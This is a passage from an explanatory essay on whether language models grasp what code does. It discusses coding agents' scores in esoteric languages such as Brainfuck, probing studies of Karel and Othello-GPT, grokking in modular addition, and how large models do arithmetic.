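In June 2026 the same researchers, with a new co-author, published *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026), a study that gave models the missing tools. It tested six coding agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them edit files, run commands and see the results. The agents worked through the same 80 problems in four of the five languages; the researchers left out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow. The agents could run their programs as often as they liked, submit up to three solutions per problem, and keep their files from one problem to the next, but they could not see the inputs or answers of the final tests.

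| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning setting | 80 | 80 | 80 | 79 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80 | 70 | 64 | 64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80 | 56 | 64 | 12 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71 | 17 | 11 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

GPT-5.4 solved 319 of 320 problems. Without these tools, its best scores had been 0, 2, 9 and 5, in the order of the table. When the researchers repeated each run twice, no score varied by more than two problems.

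The agents also had better instructions, so the tools may not account for all of this improvement. *EsoLang-Bench* prints, as a verified solution, a Shakespeare program containing the line "You are 72.", which the new study's language guide gives as an example of what is not allowed. The new guide also lists common mistakes to avoid, such as forgetting that Brainfuck receives the digit 5 as the character code 53.

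The six agents in the table scored within 6.6 percentage points of one another on SWE-Bench Verified, a test that uses real problems from Python projects, but their averages in the esoteric languages ranged from 11.3% to 99.7%. So, as sceptics have long suspected, a high score in Python doesn't show whether a model can program in a language it has hardly seen, though some of these models can.

### How the best agents did it

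For tasks in Brainfuck and Befunge-98, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 mostly wrote Python programs to generate the code instead of writing it directly. They ran the generated code and corrected the Python when something went wrong. Sharma and colleagues call this metaprogramming. The agents did it without being instructed to.

Opus 4.6 wrote its first three Brainfuck programs by hand. On the fourth problem, adding two whole numbers, it submitted a handwritten program of 1,884 characters, which failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated the 24,500-character Brainfuck program mentioned above, which passed. It reused parts of that generator for later problems.

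The generator names cells and tracks the pointer's position, bookkeeping that makes Brainfuck so error-prone by hand. If the pointer is at cell 2 and the agent needs to add to a total in cell 7, it refers to the total by name and the generator writes `>>>>>`. Copying a cell, comparing two cells and carrying a digit each become a named operation, which the agent has to get right only once. To add numbers too big for one cell, Opus 4.6 used a separate cell for each decimal digit and another for the sign.

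The researchers then forbade this strategy and required the two best agents to write Brainfuck directly. Opus 4.6 solved 27 problems, down from 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29, down from 79. Both agents also did much worse in Befunge-98. Replacing Python with another language for the generators made little difference. Opus 4.6 solved 63 problems with JavaScript and 55 with Rust, and GPT-5.4 solved 77 with JavaScript and 79 with Rust.

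The drop may exaggerate the importance of generators, because the researchers enforced the ban by removing the agents' shell, which they use to run commands, and this also took away other ways of checking their work. Even so, Opus 4.6 solved 27 problems in handwritten Brainfuck and GPT-5.4 solved 29, far more than the handful that any model solved in *EsoLang-Bench*. Only 20 of the 80 problems are Easy, so Opus 4.6 must have solved at least seven harder ones, and GPT-5.4 at least nine. The earlier finding that models can't get past the Easy level in Brainfuck did not hold when the test conditions changed.

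The ban had little effect in Whitespace and Shakespeare. Sharma and colleagues say on their project page that the agents already solved problems in these languages without a generator, but that isn't quite right for Whitespace. Before its first Whitespace problem, Opus 4.6 wrote an 84-line Python program to turn readable commands into spaces, tabs and line breaks, according to an appendix to the paper.

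### A grasp of the language or a way round it?

Sharma and colleagues say that strong agents build "a working model of the target language" as they go. A sceptic could instead say that the agents write Python because they know it from plenty of training data, and so avoid thinking in Brainfuck. When they have to write Brainfuck directly, they fail on most of the problems.

Needing a generator is poor evidence against understanding, though. A person who understood Brainfuck perfectly would also write a generator for any program of 24,500 characters, much as someone who understands multiplication uses a calculator for large numbers. The scores without generators show that the agents can't reliably keep track of a long program by themselves. That limits what they can do with the language, but it doesn't show whether they know what its commands mean.

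Writing a generator also takes some grasp of those meanings. A routine that copies any cell to any other has to empty the target first, preserve the original and leave the pointer where the next routine needs it. To get this right, the author has to know what each command does to the cells. In one recorded session, an early generator failed, and Opus 4.6 wrote that "the issue is overflow and negative numbers". This diagnosis is about what happens in memory, and the redesign based on it worked. A system that had learned only what Brainfuck programs look like would have had no reason to switch to a solution that looks nothing like ordinary Brainfuck.

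But the agents had a good deal of help. Their instructions included ready-made Brainfuck patterns for clearing, moving, copying, adding and subtracting cells, and even an outline of how to print a number. An agent could treat these as a phrasebook, combine them using concepts it had from Python and let the interpreter tell it when the combination was wrong. I​n that case, its knowledge of what programs do would be real, but most of it would be knowledge of programming in general, with a thin layer of Brainfuck on top. This is what we would expect from the earlier point about compression. (Whether models really share concepts between programming languages is a question about their activations, and neither study looked at those.)

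The training data could also have helped more than the number of Brainfuck programs suggests. In a large collection of public code, Sharma and colleagues found about one Brainfuck file for every 100,000 Python files. But writing a Brainfuck interpreter is a popular exercise, and an interpreter written in Python defines exactly what each command does. The models may therefore have been trained on many descriptions of the language but few programs written in it, in which case they mainly lacked examples of its use.

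Another experiment in the study shows how much these can differ. The researchers gave three weaker agents written advice, based on Opus 4.6's successful work, to write a generator, build reusable parts, store numbers as separate digits, and test before submitting. They then also gave the agents a small Python library of general-purpose tools, but no solutions.

| Agent and language | No help | Written advice | Advice and code |
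|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5, Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Haiku 4.5, Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The advice made almost no difference, but with the code, Sonnet 4.6 matched Opus 4.6 in Brainfuck. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini could evidently plan a solution using reliable parts but couldn't write the parts themselves. Writing them requires knowing what Brainfuck's commands do, so the sceptics are roughly right that these two agents knew what the program should accomplish but lacked a usable grasp of the language. The effect in Befunge-98 is harder to explain, because the library was just a simulator of the language and the agents could already run their programs. Perhaps a model can use an explanation of the commands better when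 it is written as a Python simulator than when it is written in prose.

Haiku 4.5 couldn't use the code either. Letting it run its programs more often didn't help, whereas Opus 4.6 improved as the researchers raised the limit above three runs per problem. Opus 4.6 solved all of the first 20 Befunge-98 problems with about half as many tokens as Sonnet 4.6 used, so its advantage didn't come from writing more.

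So the claim that language models have no concept of what rare code does is too broad. It fits Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 fairly well in Brainfuck, but not GPT-5.4 with an interpreter, unless we count only what a model can do in one attempt without running any code. The scores will date quickly, because even GPT-5.4 is no longer new and *EsoLang-Bench* is due to add at least 40 unpublished problems on 1 November 2026.

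### Learning from a book

If models fail because a language is unfamiliar, they should do better in rare languages that resemble common ones, and there is some evidence that they do. Wang, Amjith and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages*, tested models on four little-known languages, including Pyth, a very terse relative of Python. Sharma and Chopra report that adding examples to the prompt raised accuracy in Pyth from 16.7% to 30.8%, compared with a gain of less than one point in their own tests. They attribute the difference to Pyth's similarity to Python, which gives a model something familiar to build on. That is plausible, but Pyth is also easier to write than Brainfuck, so this comparison doesn't separate rarity from difficulty either.

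Rare human languages allow a similar test, and they weren't designed to be awkward. Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) asked models to translate new sentences using a linguist's grammar of Kalamang, a word list and some translated sentences. They scored each translation from 0 to 100 by how many short sequences of characters it shared with a correct one. The best model scored 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang. A person who had learned the language from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0.

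This result looks much better than anything in *EsoLang-Bench*, and it includes a human baseline, which the benchmark lacks. But part of the difference comes from the scoring. A translation with one wrong word loses a few points, while a Brainfuck program with one missing minus sign scores zero. Gemini's program for printing 1000 would have scored quite well if the test had compared it character by character with a correct program.

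The Kalamang result also seemed to show that a model can learn the rules of a language from an explanation. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* by separating the book's explanations from its translated example sentences. Almost all the improvement came from the example sentences. An ordinary translation model trained on such sentences did about as well as a language model given the whole book. Grammatical information helped more with tasks directly about grammar, such as judging whether a sentence is well formed.

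The reanalysis supports the sceptics on one point. A model can have a rule in its prompt, and perhaps even be able to state it, but get little use out of it. The weaker coding agents got little use out of the written advice, and Gemini got little out of its own correct explanation. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 also had an interpreter, which they could use to find out when they were wrong. A learner of Kalamang would need a patient speaker to get that kind of feedback, and neither the models nor the person in the experiment had one.

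## Do models represent the state behind the text?

The studies of coding agents measured what models could do but did not examine their activations. To find out whether a model keeps track of what a program does, researchers have to examine its activations while it writes the program and know what it saw in training. Two groups did both with small models they trained from scratch on artificial text. One model wrote programs for a robot, and the other learned a board game from lists of moves.

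### A robot on a grid

Karel is a teaching language from the 1970s for steering a robot around a grid. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, used five of its instructions: `move`, `turnRight`, `turnLeft`, `putMarker` and `pickMarker`. They left out loops and conditions, so a program is a list of instructions that the robot carries out in order. The grid is eight squares by eight, and obstacles block some of the squares.

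The training data came from 500,000 random programs of six to ten instructions, each run on five random grids. Each training example contained the five starting grids, the five final grids and the program, all written as text. A model with 350 million weights learned to predict this text token by token. In the test, the model received starting and final grids from 10,000 new cases and had to write a program for each. By the end of training, 92.4% of its programs turned all five starting grids into the right final grids.

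The model's training text did not include the robot's states partway through a program. Suppose the robot faces north and the program is `move`, `turnRight`, `move`. The first instruction moves it one square north, the second turns it to face east, and the third moves it one square east. The text would show where the robot started and ended up, but not its states after the first and second instructions.

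Jin and Rinard recorded the model's activations as it wrote each instruction and averaged them over the layers, which gave a list of 1,024 numbers. They trained probes to predict three facts from this list: which way the robot would face after the instruction, where it would be relative to its start, and whether there would be an obstacle in front of it. The simplest probe was linear, meaning it only multiplies the activations by weights and adds up the results. The others were small networks with one or two hidden layers. Each score in the table is the geometric mean of a probe's accuracies on the three facts, in percent.

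| Probe | After this instruction | One instruction later | Two instructions later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 61.1 | 60.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 75.1 | 72.5 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 79.2 | 77.3 |
| Knowing the current state and assuming it won't change | 100 | 83.9 | 75.6 |

The linear probe got the robot's direction right only about half the time, compared with a quarter of the time for guessing among the four directions. The larger probes did much better, but their results are harder to interpret.

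The scores for later states are interesting because the model hadn't written the later instructions yet. Only the largest probe beat the method in the last row, and only at two instructions ahead. But that method is given the exact current state, which the probes are not, and it gets worse much faster than they do. This suggests that the model's next instructions were partly determined before it wrote them.

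The model went through a stage that fits the sceptics' description well. For the first half of training, about 10% of its programs were correct, and at one point it wrote `pickMarker` nine times regardless of what the grids showed. Over the next quarter, its programs became more varied and looked much more like the training data, but only 25% were correct by the end. It had learned what programs look like but usually couldn't produce the right result. In the last quarter, more training of the same kind raised the share of correct programs to over 90%.

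The probes' scores were lowest while the model was learning the shape, then rose with the share of correct programs. Over the second half of training, a linear fit to the linear probe's scores accounts for 90% of the variation in that share (R² = 0.904). This correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because any two things that improve with training will correlate, whatever the reason, and there were only about ten measurements.

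Jin and Rinard also checked whether the model was just recalling states from its training data. Every training program had at least six instructions, so the training data never showed where a robot ends up after five or fewer. The largest probe still recovered the robot's direction 87.1% of the time after five instructions, compared with 87.6% after six. Its accuracy for position fell steadily from 93.3% after one instruction to 73.6% after six, as we would expect if errors build up. But the linear probe's accuracy for direction jumped from 51.5% to 59.9% at the sixth instruction, so the model may also have recalled some answers.

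### Did the probe do the work?

Another possible explanation for these scores is that the activations record only the text (the grids and the instructions so far) and the probe follows the instructions itself. It could have learned to do this because it is trained on the intermediate states, which the model was never given. A larger probe can do more of this work.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced a standard check for this problem, called a control task, in 2019. They tested probes that predict a word's part of speech from a model's activations. For the control, they gave each word a random part of speech and trained a new probe to predict it. The model can't have represented these random labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them. In that case, the same kind of probe's success with real parts of speech is little evidence that the model represents them.

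Random labels wouldn't help in Karel's case. A probe that had learned to follow instructions would fail on random states because they follow no rules, and we would wrongly conclude that it wasn't computing the states itself. Jin and Rinard instead kept the model, its programs and its activations, but recalculated the robot's states as if the instructions meant something else, and trained new probes to predict those states. In one version they swapped left and right. In the other they reassigned every instruction, so that `move` turned the robot left, `turnRight` moved it forward, and `turnLeft` and `pickMarker` both turned it right. For the example program, the states are as follows.

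| After | Real meanings | Left and right swapped | All reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| `move` | 1 north, facing north | 1 north, facing north | At the start, facing west |
| `turnRight` | 1 north, facing east | 1 north, facing west | 1 west, facing west |
| `move` | 1 north and 1 east, facing east | 1 north and 1 west, facing west | 1 west, facing south |

If the activations contain only a record of the text, the new probes should do as well as the old ones, because one set of rules is about as easy to learn as another. If the activations contain the real states, the new probes have to convert them into different ones and should do worse. They did do worse:

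| Probe | Real meanings | Left and right swapped | All reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

The largest probe lost the least accuracy, presumably because it could do more of the computation itself. Jin and Rinard conclude that the activations must contain more than a record of the text.

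That conclusion is a little too strong, because the comparison favored the real states in two ways. Two of the five instructions turn the robot under the real meanings, but four do when all the meanings are reassigned, which makes its direction harder to predict. The text also includes the final grids, which show where the robot ends up under the *real* meanings. So even if the model recorded only the text, that record would help a probe more with the real states than with the altered ones.

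In an appendix, Jin and Rinard describe an experiment that removes the second advantage. They replaced all the final grids with empty ones and had the model read programs instead of writing them. For the state after the last instruction the model had read, the linear probe scored 60.5% with the real meanings, 59.8% with left and right swapped, and 51.5% with everything reassigned. The difference between the real and swapped meanings almost disappeared. The difference between the real and fully reassigned meanings remained, but most of it came from the robot's direction, where the comparison is unfair.

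This doesn't show that the model lacks the states. Swapping left and right produces a mirror image, and a probe that can find the real state can easily convert it to the mirrored one. The training data also contained no empty final grids. The control supports Jin and Rinard's interpretation but doesn't rule out the other one.

Even if the model represents the states, it may not use them. Jin and Rinard changed what the probes had to predict, but they didn't change the model's activations to see whether it would write a different program. In MIT News' *LLMs develop their own understanding of reality as their language abilities improve*, Rinard called it an open question whether the model uses its states to reason about the robot, and said that "our experiments are not designed to answer this next question".

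### Othello from a list of moves

The Othello study that Andrew Ng cited, *Emergent World Representations* (2022), does include interventions. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from the moves so far.

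A list of Othello moves records which squares the players chose, but not the current colour of each disc. If Black opens at C5, the white disc at D5 is trapped and turns black. If White replies at C6, the disc at D5 turns white again. The text of this game is "C5 C6". D5 never appears in it, because the four centre squares are full from the start and the network has no token for them. But whether Black's next move is legal depends partly on the colour of the disc at D5.

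Li and colleagues trained the network on 20 million games made of random legal moves. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To test whether it had memorised games, they trained another copy without the games that open at C5, a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. A probe with one hidden layer was wrong about only 1.7% of squares at the best layer. The same kind of probe was wrong about roughly a quarter when trained on a network with random weights. This comparison helps check whether the probe is computing the board itself, because a random network also preserves some information about the moves, and the probe couldn't compute the board accurately from that. The check is imperfect, because random weights may scramble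 the moves too badly for any small probe to use. Linear probes did poorly, with errors above 20% even on the trained network.

For the intervention, Li and colleagues chose a square and adjusted the activations until the probe reported a disc of the other colour there. They had to repeat the change in several layers because the network partly undid it by recalculating the board from the earlier moves. They then compared the N moves that were legal on the altered board with the network's N most probable moves, counting each illegal move included and each legal move missed as an error. Judged against the altered board, the network averaged 0.12 errors per position with the change and 2.68 without it.

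Li and colleagues also changed discs to produce boards that can't arise in any legal game. The network made even fewer errors on these, 0.06 on average. Its training data contained no such positions to recall or interpolate between, but it predicted the moves that the rules would allow. This is the strongest evidence in either study that a network trained only on sequences can represent and use the state behind them.

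### Mine and yours

The probe with a hidden layer left some doubt about how much of the board state the network had computed and how much the probe had. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, removed most of this doubt by training a linear probe to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). It got up to 99.6% of squares right, compared with 75.0% for a linear probe trained to classify discs as black or white.

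A short calculation shows why the question matters so much. Let m be 1 for a disc that is mine and −1 for one that is yours, and let t be 1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. Then the colour of the disc is

c = m × t,

where 1 stands for black and −1 for white. A linear probe can only add up multiples of m and t, and no such sum gives the right colour in all four cases. So if the network stores m, a linear probe for colour has to fail even though the network has all the information. As with the logarithms earlier, the result depends on finding the right coordinates. It also shows that a failed probe is poor evidence that a network doesn't represent something, since the researcher may simply have asked for it in the wrong form.

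The linear probe provides one direction in the activations for each possible state of each square. To turn one of the opponent's discs into "mine", Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the matching direction to the activations. The network then made 0.10 errors on average, about the same as with the more complicated method. They also erased discs by adding the direction for "empty", which led to only 0.02 errors. Baldwin (2024) repeated the linear probes and the interventions in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* and also reported near-perfect results.

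The simplicity of this intervention matters because a complicated enough one can succeed with almost any network. For example, a network might store only the list of moves. An intervention could use the rules of Othello to compute the board from that list, change one disc, search for another list of moves that leads to the changed board, and write that list into the network. The network would then predict the right moves for the changed board and pass the test without ever storing a board.

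Sutter and colleagues proved a general version of this point in 2025. Under fairly mild assumptions, we can match any network to any algorithm if the translation can be as complicated as we like. In one of their experiments, such translations worked perfectly on language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task at all. The usual remedy is to allow only simple translations, such as linear ones, but this assumes that networks store information in a simple form.

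The worry in the translator example doesn't apply to Othello-GPT. Adding one direction to the activations involves no search through possible games, and no list of moves produces the impossible boards, so a translator could not find one. This kind of worry applies more to the Karel study, because its best scores come from its largest probes and it has no interventions to support them.

### How the network works out the board

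To find the current position, Othello-GPT has to work out the effects of many moves at once. It can't replay the game one move at a time, as a person would, because a game has up to 60 moves, the network has only eight layers, and it can't feed a finished board back in to calculate the next one.

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), an interim report from a summer research programme, describes how it seems to do this. The report identifies many separate rules that each apply to a small part of the board. For example, one rule marks B4, C4 and D4 as "yours" if a player has moved at A4 and neither B4 nor C4 is empty. This is a good guess, but it is wrong if B4 or C4 is "mine", and later layers then correct it. Other units mostly respond to the number of moves played, which helps because corners and edges are rarely legal moves early in the game.

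The network also predicts legal moves by detecting separate patterns on the board. A move is legal if a line of the opponent's discs runs from the empty square to one of the player's own discs, and 1,036 such patterns are possible. The researchers looked for single units that become active when one of a small group of patterns is present. In three of the later layers, these units covered 75.2% of the patterns almost perfectly, and 90.6% by a looser standard. Switching off one of these units in the middle layers reduced the probability of the corresponding move by 1.5% on average. In the last layer, switching one off raised the probability by 15%, so those units normally lower it. The researchers think this helps spread the probability evenly over all the legal moves, which is the best prediction when the moves in the training games are random.

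The interim report doesn't overturn the earlier results. It explains how the network arrives at its board, and the interventions show that it uses the board once it has it. But we defined a world model as including the rules by which states change, and the evidence for a board is much better than the evidence for general rules. The researchers' best guess is that Othello-GPT has only local ones, though they can't exclude a short general algorithm alongside them. (The next section takes up this question, including for networks trained on taxi routes and orbits.)

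The network doesn't always need its internal board either. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer where the network first had all 64 squares right with the layer where it first had all the legal moves right. From about the middle of the game, it sometimes had the moves right at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end. Late in the game, few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves, so a simpler method may be enough. Changing the internal board still changed the predictions in these positions, with only 0.112 errors on average. An intervention like this can show that a network uses a representation, but not that it uses nothing else, and this network appears to use the board as one of several methods.

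*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) looks for evidence that doesn't depend on probes. Yuan and Søgaard trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and tested whether a linear map could turn one model's activations into another's. After this mapping, the activations of different models were 69% to 97% similar. Yuan and Søgaard argue that the models had all learned much the same representation of the board, and that this is considerably stronger evidence than the earlier studies provide.

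The paper's own results make this hard to accept. Each model in this comparison had trained on only 20,000 games. In the paper's table of error rates, models with that much training on random games predicted an illegal move 27–38% of the time, so what they shared can't have been an accurate representation of the board. Training on the same lists of moves could alone have made their activations similar. A comparison with untrained networks would have helped to settle this, but the paper doesn't include one.

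### From small networks to large models

People now cite Othello-GPT as evidence about language models in general. *From Tokens to States*, an opinion paper (Dubois, 2026), calls it the cleanest demonstration that language models build models of the world in their activations. It may well be, but Othello-GPT has 25 million weights and learned a single game with exact rules from 20 million examples. A large language model learns about a huge number of subjects and sees far fewer examples of most of them.

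The amount of training data matters a lot even in Othello. Yuan and Søgaard trained a small version of GPT-2 from scratch on random games and measured how often its top prediction was an illegal move.

| Training games | Illegal predictions |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49.2% |
| 20,000 | 26.8% |
| 200,000 | 13.6% |
| 2 million | 10.4% |
| Nearly 24 million | Less than 0.1% |

These figures support both sides. The same network can be hopeless or nearly perfect at the same game, depending on how much of the game it has seen. A sceptic who says that models have no usable grasp of Brainfuck could accept every result about Othello-GPT and reply that models have still seen too little Brainfuck, like the network at the top of the table. Models that had already trained on ordinary text mostly did *worse* at Othello than models that started from nothing, so broad training may not reduce the number of examples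 a model needs to learn something new. But this result may have more to do with Othello than with language models, since a list of squares has little in common with ordinary text, whereas a rare programming language has a lot in common with Python.

We therefore need evidence from models that learned from ordinary text. The experiments by Balcells and colleagues provide some, but the text in them was artificial. Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025), in *Programming by Backprop*, used real code and asked a more practical question: can a model work out what a program does after seeing only its source code in training? ("Backprop" is short for backpropagation, the method that training uses to calculate how to adjust each weight.)

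The main experiment used 200 short Python programs, randomly generated from arithmetic, loops and conditions. The models were three versions of Llama 3 with 1 to 8 billion weights, which had already learned a great deal of Python. They first trained on 100 of the programs, along with example inputs and their correct outputs. They then trained on only the source code of the other 100. In the test, a model received the name of one of the second 100 programs and a number as input, and had to give the output. The prompt did not include the code, so the model had to apply what it had learned of the code during training.

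The models could do this to some extent. They were more reliable when they wrote out the steps, but sometimes gave the right output directly. In that case, the network must have processed several lines of code in a single pass, with any intermediate results in its activations and not in the text. A model that had learned only what the program looks like could have recited it, but could not have calculated the output.

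Cook and colleagues also invented ciphers that the models were very unlikely to have seen before. One shifts each letter along the alphabet by a fixed number plus the letter's position in the message. If the fixed number is 3 and positions are counted from 0, "cab" becomes "feg". Models trained on inputs and outputs for ordinary coding problems could also apply such ciphers after seeing only the ciphers' code. The ability therefore carried over to a different kind of program, at least within Python.

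These results count against the claim that models know only the form of code, but they apply just to a language the models know well. Although the programs were new to the models, the meaning of a loop or a plus sign was already familiar to them. Cook and colleagues tested only behaviour and didn't use probes, so we don't know whether the models go through the same intermediate states as a computer running the program or find the output some other way. They also trained each model only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

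The order of training mattered. When the models saw all the source code before practising with inputs and outputs, ordinary training on worked examples mostly failed to connect the two. Reinforcement learning, in which the model tries to solve problems and training favours the attempts that succeed, worked much better. So a model can have a program stored in its weights and still be unable to run it until it gets the right kind of practice. Someone who tested the model before that practice might have concluded that it had learned only what the program looks like.

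Cook and colleagues also gave models the same procedures as descriptions in English, which worked far less well than code. This is some evidence against the idea that the models had extracted the procedure itself, because the procedure was the same in both cases. A sceptic can say that what the models learned was still tied to the form it was presented in. It's also possible that English is a worse way to write down an algorithm.

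## Do networks learn a general rule or many local ones?

Othello-GPT seems to work out the state of its board with many local rules, each of which works for a small part of the board. But some networks do find a general rule. The clearest example is a small network that learned clock arithmetic from less than a third of the possible sums. It is a counterexample to the view, which a sceptic could draw from Othello-GPT, that networks only learn rules that work near their training examples.

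### Adding on a clock

Eight hours after seven o'clock is three o'clock. The sum is 15, and we subtract 12 because the clock starts again after 12. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) taught a one-layer network to add modulo 113, as on a clock with 113 hours. They trained it on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. The network received each number as a separate symbol, so nothing in its input indicated that 7 comes just before 8.

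The network soon got all its training sums right but did badly on sums it had not trained on. After around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), its accuracy on these unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking, after a word for deep understanding in a Robert Heinlein novel. Beckmann and Queloz recount that somebody discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

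Nanda and his co-authors then found that the network gets its answers by turning each number into an angle and adding the angles. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so 7 becomes 210° and 8 becomes 240°. They add up to 450°, which is a full turn plus 90°, and 90° is three o'clock. The network doesn't need to subtract 12, because a full turn brings the hand back to where it started.

The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which are the coordinates of the tip of the hand. Let w be the angle for one hour. Two standard identities give the coordinates for the sum of a and b:

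cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

For 7 + 8, the first line is (−0.87)(−0.5) − (−0.5)(−0.87) = 0. The second is (−0.5)(−0.5) + (−0.87)(−0.87), which is 1 apart from rounding. These are the coordinates of a hand at 90°. The network then gives each possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is highest when c is the right answer:

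| Answer c | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for 7 + 8 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | −1 |

On a single clock with 113 hours, an answer that is off by one would score 0.998, almost as much as the right one. The network avoids this problem by adding up the scores from five clocks, whose hands move 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 steps of 360°/113 per hour. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores about −2.

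Several tests support this account. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. When the researchers deleted everything else from the scores, the penalty on the network's predictions fell by 70%. When they removed the ten directions in the activations that carry the five clocks, the penalty rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73, or −log(1/113), from giving every answer the same probability. So the finished network appears to rely almost entirely on the clocks.

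### What happened before the jump

The network learned gradually, even though its accuracy on new sums jumped suddenly. Nanda and colleagues divide the training into three phases. The network memorised its training sums in the first 1,400 epochs or so. From then until about epoch 9,400 it built the clocks, while its predictions for new sums stayed as poor as before. Only in the last phase, up to about epoch 14,000, did it lose the memorised answers and start to get new sums right. Anyone who looked only at its answers during the second phase would have concluded that it was still only memorising.

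The networks seem to have learned the clocks mainly because of weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight a little at each step. The clocks solve the problem with smaller weights than a memorised table needs. Networks trained without weight decay or something similar never generalised. Weight decay is therefore a rough substitute for L(H), the length of the hypothesis, which the training penalty leaves out. With enough training sums, there was no delay, and the networks improved on old and new sums together.

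Others have since found the same kind of solution in different networks. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) studies it in an even simpler two-layer network and traces it to a "lottery ticket" mechanism. Roughly, some frequencies happen to get a head start from the random initial weights, and training amplifies them. The details vary, though. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier work in which networks like Nanda's used three to eight frequencies, while simpler ones used every available frequency (56 on a 113-hour clock). Other training settings produced different kinds of mechanism. As its title suggests, the paper looks for one abstract algorithm behind them all.

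In the earlier example with logarithms, we had to choose the coordinates ourselves. Here the network found suitable coordinates on its own, from symbols with no given order. One can still call this interpolation, since the network fills gaps in a table, but it does so on a circle, where filling the gaps means following the rule.

It is also a very favourable case. The domain is tiny, the rule is exact, and the network was trained on 30% of all possible sums, thousands of times over. No language model is trained on 30% of all possible Python programs. The rule is also general only within the table, since the network has no symbol for 113 and so can't take a sum outside the table as input.

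### Addition in large models

Large language models learn to add from ordinary text, only a small part of which is sums. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) searched four openly available models for the units that produce answers to problems with numbers up to 300, such as 226 − 68. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 units in each of the later layers, roughly 1.5% of each layer's units, were enough to produce correct answers.

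They matched 91% of these units to simple rules. One unit becomes active in subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and makes numbers in that range more likely. Others respond when a number is even, has a certain digit in a certain place, or equals the other number in the problem. A few rules together can determine the answer, though no single rule does. Suppose the correct answer is 158. One unit makes answers from 150 to 180 more likely, another does the same for answers ending in 8, and a third for answers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158, 168 and 178 fit the first two rules, and of these only 158 fits the third.

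Nikankin and colleagues tested this by switching units off. Switching off all the units for one kind of rule lowered accuracy on the problems it covers by 29 points on average, from 95%, and lowered it less on other problems. Switching off the units for all the rules that apply to a given problem lowered accuracy much more. They also examined versions of one model, Pythia-6.9B, saved during training. The earliest version that could do arithmetic well already relied on such rules, and the model built up more of them gradually. They found no sign of a change from one method to another like the one in the clock network. They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers.

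Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and a close relative of a third, and reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They say that all three use a version of the clock algorithm. In these models, each number from 0 to 99 lies on a helix, a curve like a coiled spring. A number's size determines how far along the helix it lies, and its place in a repeating cycle determines its position around the coil. The models use cycles of length 2, 5, 10 and 100 at once, so nine quantities describe a number *a*: *a* itself, and a cosine and a sine for each cycle.

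We can add 36 and 59 this way. On the cycle of length 10, 36 is six tenths of the way round and 59 is nine tenths. Together they make one and a half turns, which is half a turn past the start, so the last digit of the sum is 5. On the cycle of length 100, 0.36 and 0.59 of a turn add up to 0.95, so the sum could be 95 or 195. The position along the spring rules out 195.

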